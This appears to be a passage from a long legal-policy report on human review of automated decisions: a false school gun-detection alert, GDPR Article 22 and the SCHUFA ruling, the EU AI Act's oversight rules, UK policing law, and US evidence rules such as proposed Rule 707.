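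This was mainly a failure of communication, though two earlier steps contributed. The company's reviewers had wrongly confirmed that the image showed a gun, perhaps because they knew the software had flagged it. The company's spokesperson said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen disagreed, and WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes several officers deciding that the picture looked more like a bag. But the officers had already searched him, which would have made the bag easier to recognise.

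The district had also sent the alert to the principal before its own reviewers reached a decision. If she had received only confirmed alerts, she would have had nothing to pass on. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends the alerts only to its security team. Its safety director says the district has had no false positives, but he also describes alerts caused by toy weapons, so he may be using a narrow definition.

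Waiting for the reviewers would have delayed the principal by about two minutes. With a real gunman, people could die in that time. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. A principal who receives every alert will therefore nearly always see a false alarm or something harmless, and has to rely on the cancellation each time.

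#### What came after the search

The police established within a few minutes that Allen was unarmed, and they removed the handcuffs. The later investigation led to new training and reminders about who should call whom, but it could not undo what had happened to Allen, whose family says he is now in therapy.

Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. *Omnilert Litigation*, an account by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, says that police handcuffed and searched all four. It alleges that the principal forwarded a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active. A screenshot does not update when someone cancels the alert, so forwarding it passes on the mistake without the correction. The lawyers want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch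 system, and they want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers.

Omnilert could argue that the later decisions of school staff and police caused the harm. Michele Gilman, a law professor interviewed in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), says that those decisions "don't necessarily erase" the company's own negligence. The students would still have to prove a direct link between Omnilert's product and what happened to them. The two-minute cancellation makes that harder because it shows that the district's reviewers corrected the company's mistake before anyone called the police.

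The police found nothing illegal on Allen, so no criminal court has had to decide whether to suppress evidence from the search. If they had found drugs, prosecutors might have relied on *Herring v. United States* (2009). In that case, officers in Alabama arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer still listed a warrant that had been invalid for months. They found drugs and a gun before a clerk discovered the mistake. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because it considered the failure to update the records isolated carelessness, which did not justify suppression.

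A prosecutor could say the same about a single overlooked text message. That argument would be weaker if the police kept acting on cancelled alerts, because the Court left open the possibility of suppressing evidence when such carelessness is reckless or recurring. A defendant would need records showing when each alert went out, who cancelled it and whether the officers could have known about the cancellation.

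## What do laws on automated decisions require of the human reviewer?

The European Union and the United Kingdom restrict important decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, but neither has settled how much involvement is enough. The EU's highest court has ruled that a computer score can itself count as the decision if whoever acts on it relies on it heavily. UK police can sometimes let an automated decision take effect and have a person reconsider it afterwards.

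### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

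An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In Europe, Michigan would have needed one of these exceptions for its fraud software.

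Many other countries have similar rules. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, court cases and official documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

European regulators reject a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a company could avoid the article by having an employee click "approve". Their guidance requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant information. A survey of European cases by FPF (2022), a privacy think tank, likewise concludes that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement. An introductory passage of the GDPR describes such decisions as made "without any human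 intervention", but LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British guide, notes that such passages are only indicative.

The officer who confirmed Dunn's match had the authority to reject it. Whether her involvement was meaningful depends on what she did with the two pictures, and the file may not show that. According to Green, some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a warning sign. This is a weak test when the software is accurate. If a program is right in 98 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98 times and a reviewer who never looks agrees 100 times. An inspector would learn more from how long the reviewer spent on each case and which records she opened.

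### How a credit score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the decisions.

The case reached the EU's highest court, which had never interpreted Article 22 before, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judgment, Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually known as *SCHUFA*. The judges reasoned as follows:

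1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the score was "based solely on automated processing".
3. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant.
4. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision. Article 22 prohibits it unless one of the exceptions applies.

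The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain the score, but it generally would not have the information to do so. Companies could then escape Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

The ruling makes it less important whether the bank employee had the power to say yes. She may have had that power and still followed the score almost every time. This addresses the first concern better, because it accounts for the machine's influence as well as the reviewer's job description.

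It is still unclear how strongly a score must influence a decision, and a refusal rate does not measure that influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 people with low scores. The scores mattered little if its staff would have refused 93 of them without seeing the scores, but a great deal if they would have refused only 50. The court did not have to tell these situations apart, because the German court's question already stated that lenders drew strongly on the score.

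### When software sorts the cases first

Even before *SCHUFA*, *Is That Your Final Decision?* identified five complications in applying Article 22 to decisions with several stages. An invented council that receives 1,000 applications for a hardship grant has all of them. Its software sorts the applicants by risk of fraud:

| Group | Applicants | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 600 | The software pays the grant |
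| Medium risk | 300 | A caseworker decides, but can award no more than a limit the software has set |
| High risk | 100 | The software refuses the grant |

1. **Some people get no human input.** The council can truthfully report that caseworkers decided 300 applications, but that does not help the 100 people whom the software refused.
2. **The decision is hard to locate.** For a medium-risk applicant, it could be the risk score, the limit or the caseworker's letter.
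3. **Effects may be possible or actual.** The software could have refused any of the 600 people it paid. If Article 22 covers only those it actually harmed, the council cannot know whose cases the law covers until the software has run.
4. **Early steps can rule out later outcomes.** A caseworker may study an application carefully and conclude that the family needs £800, but she cannot award it if the software has set a limit of £300.
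5. **The last step gets most of the attention.** A lawyer may examine the caseworker's letter closely and never ask who chose the risk categories.

*SCHUFA* helps most with the second and fifth complications because it lets a court treat an earlier step as the decision. It may also help with the fourth, since a limit that nobody can exceed has more influence than a score that lenders usually follow. It does not settle the third. The first is simpler for the 100 people the software refused, provided the court looks at each person's case rather than the whole process.

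Software can also act after people have given their judgements. In a talk for the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law (2020), Binns listed combining human decisions as one of software's three typical roles, along with supporting decisions and sorting cases. If three caseworkers each rate an applicant and a program turns the ratings into a refusal, no person has made the final decision, even though people supplied all the judgements behind it.

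A flag can significantly affect a person even if it only starts an investigation. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes a challenge to SyRI, a Dutch government system that reported people at higher risk of fraud. The court held that submitting a risk report had a significant effect on the person, although the report had no legal effect. The court took this into account when considering whether SyRI violated the right to private life, but did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

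### What the rules require of police

Police work on crime falls under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless EU or national law authorises them. The authorising law must give her at least a right to human intervention. The directive makes no exception for consent or contracts, which makes sense because few suspects could freely refuse.

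This does little to address the second concern, since a national parliament may let software decide first as long as a person can step in later. The wording is close enough to Article 22 that a court might apply the reasoning in *SCHUFA* to a face match that officers nearly always act on, but the court in *SCHUFA* interpreted only the GDPR.

EU rules on airline passengers are stricter. Airlines send booking data to a government unit in each country, which automatically compares it with police databases and with criteria for identifying possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person at the unit must review each match before passing it to the police. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the EU court noted that in 2018 and 2019 these reviews rejected the matches for at least five out of six people the automated comparison had identified.

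The court went well beyond requiring that a person look at the match:

- The unit must give reviewers objective criteria for deciding whether a match is correct and whether the processing was discriminatory.
- It must keep records so that others can check the reviews.
- The police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the computer's where appropriate, and may not take an adverse decision on the automated result alone.
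- The unit may not use self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. The court was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such software had picked someone.

These requirements address both concerns better than Article 22 does. The review comes before the police act, and the reviewer has written criteria to check the match against. She still knows that the passenger was selected by a computer, so the criteria may reduce the influence of the computer's match on her without removing it.

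### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Its high-risk category includes many systems for policing, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

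Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch between the duty and the causes of the bias, because Article 14 puts the duty on the supplier, which controls the screen and the instructions, while a police department controls its officers' workload, training and time. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. They argue that Article 26 should still be read as covering the bias, so far as the organisation controls the causes.

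Laux and Ruschemeier think a supplier could not comply with Article 14 just by displaying a warning, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They are right that awareness alone is a modest goal, since an officer who knows about automation bias may still have only thirty seconds to compare two faces.

Enforcement would also be difficult. One wrong confirmation rarely proves bias, since a careful officer can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at how quickly the officer confirmed each match. For some decisions, such as whether a hiring process was fair, people may not agree on what the unbiased answer would have been.

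Suppliers could also avoid Article 14. The AI Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, and suppliers judge that risk themselves. One exemption covers software that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on software that is only meant to support them.

#### Two people must confirm a match

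The AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, such as the program that picked Dunn. Nobody may act on the identification or base a decision on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule would have barred the patrol officers from stopping Dunn at 9:14 on the basis of the match.

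The benefit depends on how independently the two people judge. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 machine matches were right, and an officer who judged independently confirmed 90 percent of right matches and 10 percent of wrong ones. If a second officer is equally accurate and the two officers' errors are unrelated, about 95 percent of the matches they both confirm are right. If the program strongly sways both officers, so that each confirms 45 percent of wrong matches, that share falls to half. Both figures would probably be worse in practice, because the same lookalike may fool both officers. The Act requires separate checks but does not require the supplier to hide the score or the first officer's answer.

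The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are some of the most important uses of such systems, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on national legislatures.

#### Which duties apply now

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
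|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Has applied since May 2018 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Applies through national laws |
| Individual review of passenger matches | Applies through national laws |
| AI Act: no adverse decision based solely on police use of live face recognition in public | Has applied since February 2025 |
| AI Act: human oversight, awareness of automation bias and two-person confirmation | Postponed to December 2027 for uses such as policing and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
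| UK policing rules in the 2025 Act | Fully in force since February 2026 |

When the oversight duties apply, meeting them does not automatically satisfy Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a lender could train its staff about automation bias and give them full authority, yet still rely so heavily on a score that the score counts as the decision under *SCHUFA*.

### Can British police act first and review later?

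UK police can now make significant decisions by solely automated means in some circumstances. Previously, they could do so only if the law required or authorised it, according to *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with new sections of the Data Protection Act 2018, set out in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

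Section 50A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, so a decision can count as solely automated even if a person took part. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing the involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect.

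Police can now make such decisions more freely, but section 50C normally requires four safeguards. They must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, let her obtain human intervention and let her contest the result. They can skip all four if three conditions hold:

1. They need the exemption for a listed reason, such as avoiding the obstruction of an investigation, preventing crime or protecting national security.
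2. They reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.
3. A person is meaningfully involved in the reconsideration.

These conditions do not suspend the decision in the meantime, and "as soon as reasonably practicable" is not a fixed deadline. The government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, confirms that reconsideration comes after the decision.

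Suppose software wrongly concludes that a man released from prison has broken his curfew, and orders his return on Friday night. If an officer first looks at the case on Monday and cancels the order, the man has lost a weekend. The EU's GDPR also allows human intervention after a decision, although *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, calls this a safeguard that the GDPR lacks. The more important difference is that the man may not learn that software made the decision, and so may not know to challenge it.

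The exemption is better than an ordinary right to human review in one respect, because the police have to reconsider the decision even if the person doesn't request it, as Article 22 would require. An automatic review would help someone like Teddy Broe in Michigan, who never saw the agency's messages.

The exemption removes data protection safeguards but not other legal requirements, so an officer who arrests someone still needs reasonable grounds for suspicion. Section 50B separately restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, by requiring police to have either the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. A face match like Dunn's would fall under this restriction if the alert itself counted as a significant decision. British courts would have to decide that for themselves, because *SCHUFA*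 came after Brexit and does not bind them.

### Do these laws ask for something people cannot do?

Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the human oversight that laws require, and that these laws make faulty software look safe enough to use.

Green tests three things that official guidance associates with meaningful oversight. The first is the power to overrule the software. American judges already have it, but in several places they used it mainly to detain people whom the software had recommended releasing. The second is understanding how the software works. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The third is weighing all the relevant information without depending on the software. Studies have found that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. Green also cites research on live face recognition in London,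 where police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were.

Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green's example of the second flaw is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face match. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the police investigation. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had made serious mistakes, but other people had chosen to buy the system, and a rule that makes the reviewer responsible can protect those people.

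#### Replies to Green

The evidence on reviewers is less one-sided than Green suggests. He mentions the Allegheny County call workers who caught many scores that were too low, but gives more weight to studies in which people did badly. Calling judges' departures from a score harmful assumes the score reflects the right goal, which is doubtful when judges are showing mercy to young defendants. This objection is weaker for a face match, where accuracy is the only goal.

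Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court said a score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Green argues that if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it. A court could avoid the contradiction by letting a score change the sentence in close cases, as long as no sentence rested on the score alone. But the Wisconsin court did not defend Loomis's sentence that way, and a judge may not know in which cases the score changed her decision.

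A reviewer can also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as treating the applicant as a person. These purposes are a good reason to keep the reviewer, but they don't justify telling the public that she will catch the software's errors.

Green would keep human reviewers, but he would require an agency to justify the software in writing before using it. The justification would have to include evidence that people can oversee the software as planned, and the public or an elected body would then have to approve. He would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. The main objection is cost, since a small council could struggle to run experiments on every program it buys. That is a reason to save the fullest tests for decisions that can do serious harm, and perhaps to share results between agencies, but agencies would still need evidence that human review works.

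His claim that even perfect oversight would legitimise unjust systems is a different kind of argument. If police should not use face recognition at all, the problem is the decision to use it, which no rule about reviewers could solve.

### When an official simply follows the machine

People in the UK can also challenge a public body's decision through judicial review, in which a court considers only whether the decision was lawful. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest how existing rules could apply to an official who relied too much on software, though at the time courts had not yet used them this way.

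Suppose the hardship-grant software only recommends refusing an applicant, and a caseworker follows the recommendation. The applicant could make three arguments:

- **The caseworker ignored something relevant.** The file contained an eviction notice, and she considered only the software's rating.
- **She gave up her discretion.** The law left the choice to her, but she treated the recommendation as binding.
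- **She did not make proper inquiries.** She never took reasonable steps to find out the facts she needed.

The first argument may be the easiest to prove, because if the decision plainly overlooked the eviction notice, the court does not need to ask whether automation bias was the reason.

A claim that officials routinely defer to the software is harder to prove. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a system in which every case flagged as high risk ends in an adverse decision. That pattern is suspicious, but accurate flags could also produce it. The applicant would need to know how often officials went against the software, and ideally what they did when the case file contradicted it. The government may not have collected that information or made it public.

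Even if the applicant wins, the court will usually cancel the refusal and send the case back instead of awarding the grant. The caseworker who reconsiders it may see the same recommendation.

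## How do courts decide whether machine output can be used as evidence?

US federal judges apply two main tests to machine output. The lawyer offering it must show that it is what she says it is and, if an expert presents it, that the expert's method is reliable. Output offered without an expert may not have to pass the second test, and a proposed rule that would require it has stalled. In 2000, England's criminal courts began to presume that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. These rules mainly concern the machine. A court usually won't learn whether a person who agreed with the machine made up her own mind unless a lawyer knows to ask.

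Many police departments treat a face match only as a lead, so a jury may never hear about it. But suppose prosecutors charge Dunn with stealing the drill and want to show jurors the program's match and have the officer who confirmed it testify.

### Is the printout genuine?

The prosecutor must first *authenticate* the match under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. She needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the printout is what she claims, even if the judge isn't convinced. For the output of a "process or system", Rule 901(b)(9) lets her do this by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can sign a certificate about the system instead of testifying in court.

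The words "accurate result" mix up whether a record is genuine with whether it is correct. Dunn's printout could be a genuine record of a wrong match. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried argues that judges should apply a stricter standard to whether a system works than to whether its output is authentic, and he wants Rule 901(b)(9) repealed. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, agreed that the provision is an odd fit for a rule on authenticity but kept it for now because of simpler devices, such as electric scales.

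*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, looked for federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under the provision. It found 19, and the party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in two of them. Most concerned phones, computers, location data and similar records, and none involved anything as simple as a scale. These opinions are a poor guide to everyday practice, since lawyers often agree that a record is genuine and no judge has to write about it.

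Some of those judges did take accuracy seriously. A court in Mississippi refused to accept certificates for data tracking a UPS truck because they did not address whether the system was accurate. But even a judge who applies Rule 901(b)(9) as strictly as possible learns only about the system. The reviewing officer could authenticate Dunn's match by explaining how she uploads a still and what the program does with it, without saying what she thought of the two faces or when she thought it.

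### Is the expert's method reliable?

Rule 702 covers opinions from witnesses with special knowledge or training. The judge must find that such an opinion more likely than not meets four requirements before the jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors that judges still use, including whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other specialists accept it.

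Suppose a trained face examiner, who saw the program's answer before she compared the pictures, is ready to testify that Dunn is the thief. A judge could put each requirement to the program and to the examiner:

| Requirement of Rule 702 | Question about the program | Question about the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| The opinion will help the jury | Does a score of 94 mean anything to a juror? | Can she see something in the pictures that jurors can't? |
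| It rests on sufficient facts or data | Was the still clear enough to search with? | Did she have anything to go on besides the still, the photograph and the score? |
| The method is reliable | How often is the program wrong with stills like this one? | How often do examiners confirm a wrong match after seeing a high score? |
| The expert applied the method reliably | Did the operator use the program as its makers intended? | Did she write down the thief's features before she looked at Dunn? |

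Rule 702 doesn't stop a judge from asking the questions on the right, but its text doesn't mention independence, so Dunn's lawyer would have to make the argument. His best argument is probably about the third requirement, because an error rate measured on ordinary pairs of faces, judged without a score, doesn't apply to what she did.

#### An expert who repeats the software

Judges have rejected experts who relied on software without checking it. *AI Takes the Stand*, by the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, contrasts two cases. In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, the judge excluded a 172-page expert report that AI had generated within three days. In *United States v. Sterlingov*, a criminal case over a service for hiding the origin of bitcoin, the judge admitted findings from software that traces payments, because the prosecution had laid an adequate foundation for them.

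The Celsius report was an easy case. An examiner who defers to a well-tested face-matching program is harder to challenge, because she can explain how it works, give its error rate and honestly say that she agrees with it. Her opinion may be as reliable as the program's answer only because it repeats that answer. She then satisfies Rule 702 in form, and the judge has no obvious ground for excluding her testimony. But jurors who hear about the match and then hear her opinion may treat them as two independent pieces of evidence.

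Rule 403 fits this problem better. It lets a judge exclude evidence when its value is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will mislead the jury or needlessly repeat other evidence. Dunn's lawyer could argue that the prosecution should present the match or the examiner, but not both, though to win he would need to know what was on the examiner's screen.

### What if there is no expert?

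A prosecutor might introduce the match without calling an examiner, either with a certificate or through the officer who ran the search. In the May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, writes that Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion but is "not clearly applicable" when nobody testifies as an expert. One of his examples is a face match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

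The rule against hearsay probably doesn't help either. It excludes many statements made outside court, mainly because the other side can't question the speaker, but a program couldn't be questioned even in court.

The gap may be narrower than it looks, because a judge could still apply Rule 702 even if it is "not clearly applicable," and the official note to Rule 902(13) says that a certificate does not prevent the other side from objecting that the information is unreliable. But the objector lacks a rule that plainly puts the burden of proving reliability on the party offering the output.

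The officer might add that she compared the faces herself and thinks they match. If she is not an expert, Rule 701 applies, which allows an ordinary witness to give an opinion that is based on her own perception and helps the jury. When a witness identifies someone in a video, judges usually want a reason to think she can recognise him better than the jurors could, such as having known him for years. The reviewing officer had never heard of Dunn until the program named him. Of all the federal rules, this one comes closest to a test of whether the human adds anything to the machine's answer, although judges developed it for witnesses such as neighbours and probation officers.

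### Proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a new rule, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under the first version, a judge could admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The rule would cover only findings that would count as expert opinion if a person gave them, and it exempted simple scientific instruments. A thermometer reading would be exempt, but Dunn's match would probably have to meet the requirements.

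The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held hearings on January 15 and 29, 2026, and received more than 70 written comments, according to its agenda book (2026). Five witnesses spoke at the first hearing, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described lawyers there as sceptical. The schedule for the second hearing included the ACLU, the American Association for Justice (a national civil justice bar association), and Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

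According to LexVisio (2026), the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. That is right when an expert testifies, but less convincing when a party introduces the output through a certificate or a witness who only operated the machine, which are the cases the committee wrote the rule for.

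Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law group, pointed out that, taken literally, it covers anything that comes out of a computer printer. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her wording is more useful because it would exclude the shop camera's video of the theft but cover the face-search program's conclusion that Dunn was the most likely match, which can be wrong in ways a juror cannot see. It would also cover older software that nobody would call AI, such as an accounting program that calculates how much money is missing.

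Critics also worried that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts by setting out how to get machine findings admitted without them. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her argument is stronger, because a lawyer who can already offer the output under a lower standard gains nothing from a stricter rule.

There was disagreement about the standard too. In written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) packet for the first hearing, one witness objected to making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into a world of models and algorithms. But under separate standards, the same program would face one set of requirements when an expert presented its output and another when nobody did, and lawyers would choose whichever was easier.

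The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Some commenters said there was no problem to solve yet, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association responded that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts.

#### The second draft

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It repeats the four requirements instead of referring to Rule 702, and makes two larger changes:

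- The party offering the output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low rate of error.
- That party would have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.

Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represents the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether independent evaluators can access it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it rarely errs.

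The question about similar circumstances would be valuable in Dunn because the prosecutor would have to show before trial that the program works on blurred stills. The question about records also matters, because a police department that kept only the top candidate could not show how close the other nineteen candidates had come.

The new wording still has a weakness that Roth's did not. Lawyers could argue at length about whether a program makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", but a jury needs to know whether the program reached a conclusion and how often such conclusions are wrong.

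The draft also gives the jury less explanation than the judge. An expert would ordinarily explain the system at the admissibility hearing, but the prosecutor could then present the output at trial without one. The note acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination "is a concern" and suggests that the judge tell jurors not to assume a machine is right. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to question. A warning from the judge is a poor substitute for that questioning because it gives jurors a general reason for doubt but doesn't help them decide how much to doubt a particular match.

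Neither version of the new rule would apply to the officer's confirmation. If she testified that she agreed with the program, her opinion would fall under the rules on witnesses, and the new rule would cover only the program's output.

#### Why the proposal stalled

The committee decided on May 7, 2026 not to publish the second draft for comment. It wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine the draft first, partly to find out whether courts need a new rule. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists the proposals that the judiciary published that August. They include changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but no Rule 707.

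The committee planned to discuss the draft with outside experts at its October 15 meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) placed in Boston. The project's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. The rule cannot take effect before December 2029, even if the committee revives it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. But the wait may show little, because defendants who never learn that software was involved will not object, and judges will not write opinions on the issue in their cases.

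### Whom can a defendant question?

The rules so far apply in both civil and criminal cases. A criminal defendant also has a constitutional right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), this right generally bars prosecutors from using a *testimonial* statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, unless the person who made it either testifies, or is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to question her.

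In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court applied a defendant's right to confront witnesses to laboratory certificates. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), it held that prosecutors could not send a colleague to testify in place of the analyst who had signed a report on a driver's blood alcohol. A machine had measured the alcohol, but the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived sealed and that he had followed the proper steps, and the driver was entitled to question him about those statements.

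Federal appeals courts have treated a machine's own output differently. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit let a laboratory director testify about blood tests that technicians had run, because the data came from the instruments and an instrument is not a witness. Put together, the decisions give an odd result:

| Who or what produced the finding | Can the defendant insist on questioning someone? |
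|---|---|
| An analyst who signed a report for use as evidence | Yes, the analyst |
| A supervisor whose opinion depends on that report being true | Yes, and questioning the supervisor is not enough |
| An instrument or program that produced raw output | Often nobody, beyond whoever presents the output |

So the more of the work a laboratory hands over to software, the fewer people a defendant may have a right to question.

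#### An "independent" opinion in Arizona

The middle row comes from *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). An analyst at a state laboratory tested substances that police had seized from Jason Smith and recorded that they included methamphetamine and marijuana. She left the laboratory before the trial, so prosecutors called another analyst, who had never tested the substances. He read her notes and report and gave what the state called his independent opinion that the substances were drugs.

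In Smith v. Arizona, the state argued that the absent analyst's notes merely explained how the testifying expert had formed his opinion. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the notes supported his opinion only if they were true. The jury was therefore in effect relying on the analyst's statements, and Smith could not question her. The Court left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

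Lower courts disagree about how broadly the decision applies. According to the committee's research, most read it as barring an expert from relying on a testimonial report, even if he never describes the report to the jury. That reading would conflict with Rule 703, which lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably do so. Furman expects the Supreme Court to settle the question soon.

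*Smith* is the closest US law comes to a test of whether a second analyst's opinion is independent. The Court examined where the opinion came from instead of relying on its label. But its reasoning protects defendants from the untested statements of absent people. If the second analyst had adopted a program's answer, a court that followed *Washington* could find that there was no absent witness.

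If the officer testifies, cross-examination can reveal facts that the other rules miss. Dunn's lawyer can ask her when she first saw his name, whether she knew the score and how many matches she had rejected that month. A supervisor reading from her file could not answer most of these questions, so there is a good practical reason to insist that the person who made the comparison testify.

#### Software that interprets mixed DNA

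DNA from a gun or a door handle often comes from several people. *Probabilistic genotyping* software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the DNA results would be if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if a stranger did instead. No analyst could do this calculation by hand, so the ratio the software produces is used as the evidence.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a program called STRmix calculated that the DNA on a gun was 49 million times more likely if Daniel Gissantaner had contributed to it than if he had not. He would have supplied only about 7 percent of the DNA in a three-person mixture. The trial judge excluded the result under Rule 702, but the Sixth Circuit reversed, citing tests and published studies of the software and its wide use in laboratories.

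John Wakefield, whom a New York jury convicted of murder, argued that he could not confront the evidence against him without the source code of another program, TrueAllele. New York's highest court rejected that argument in 2022. The program's developer had testified, and Wakefield's lawyer had been able to question him. By contrast, a New Jersey appeals court in *State v. Pickett* (2021) ordered the prosecution to let defence experts examine TrueAllele's code under conditions that protected the company's secrets. That court was ruling on what the defence needed to challenge the program's reliability, not on the right to confront witnesses.

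Access to the code is probably more useful than a day of questioning the developer. He can say what he meant the program to do, but questioning him will not reveal a mistake he never noticed. An outside expert who can run the software might find it.

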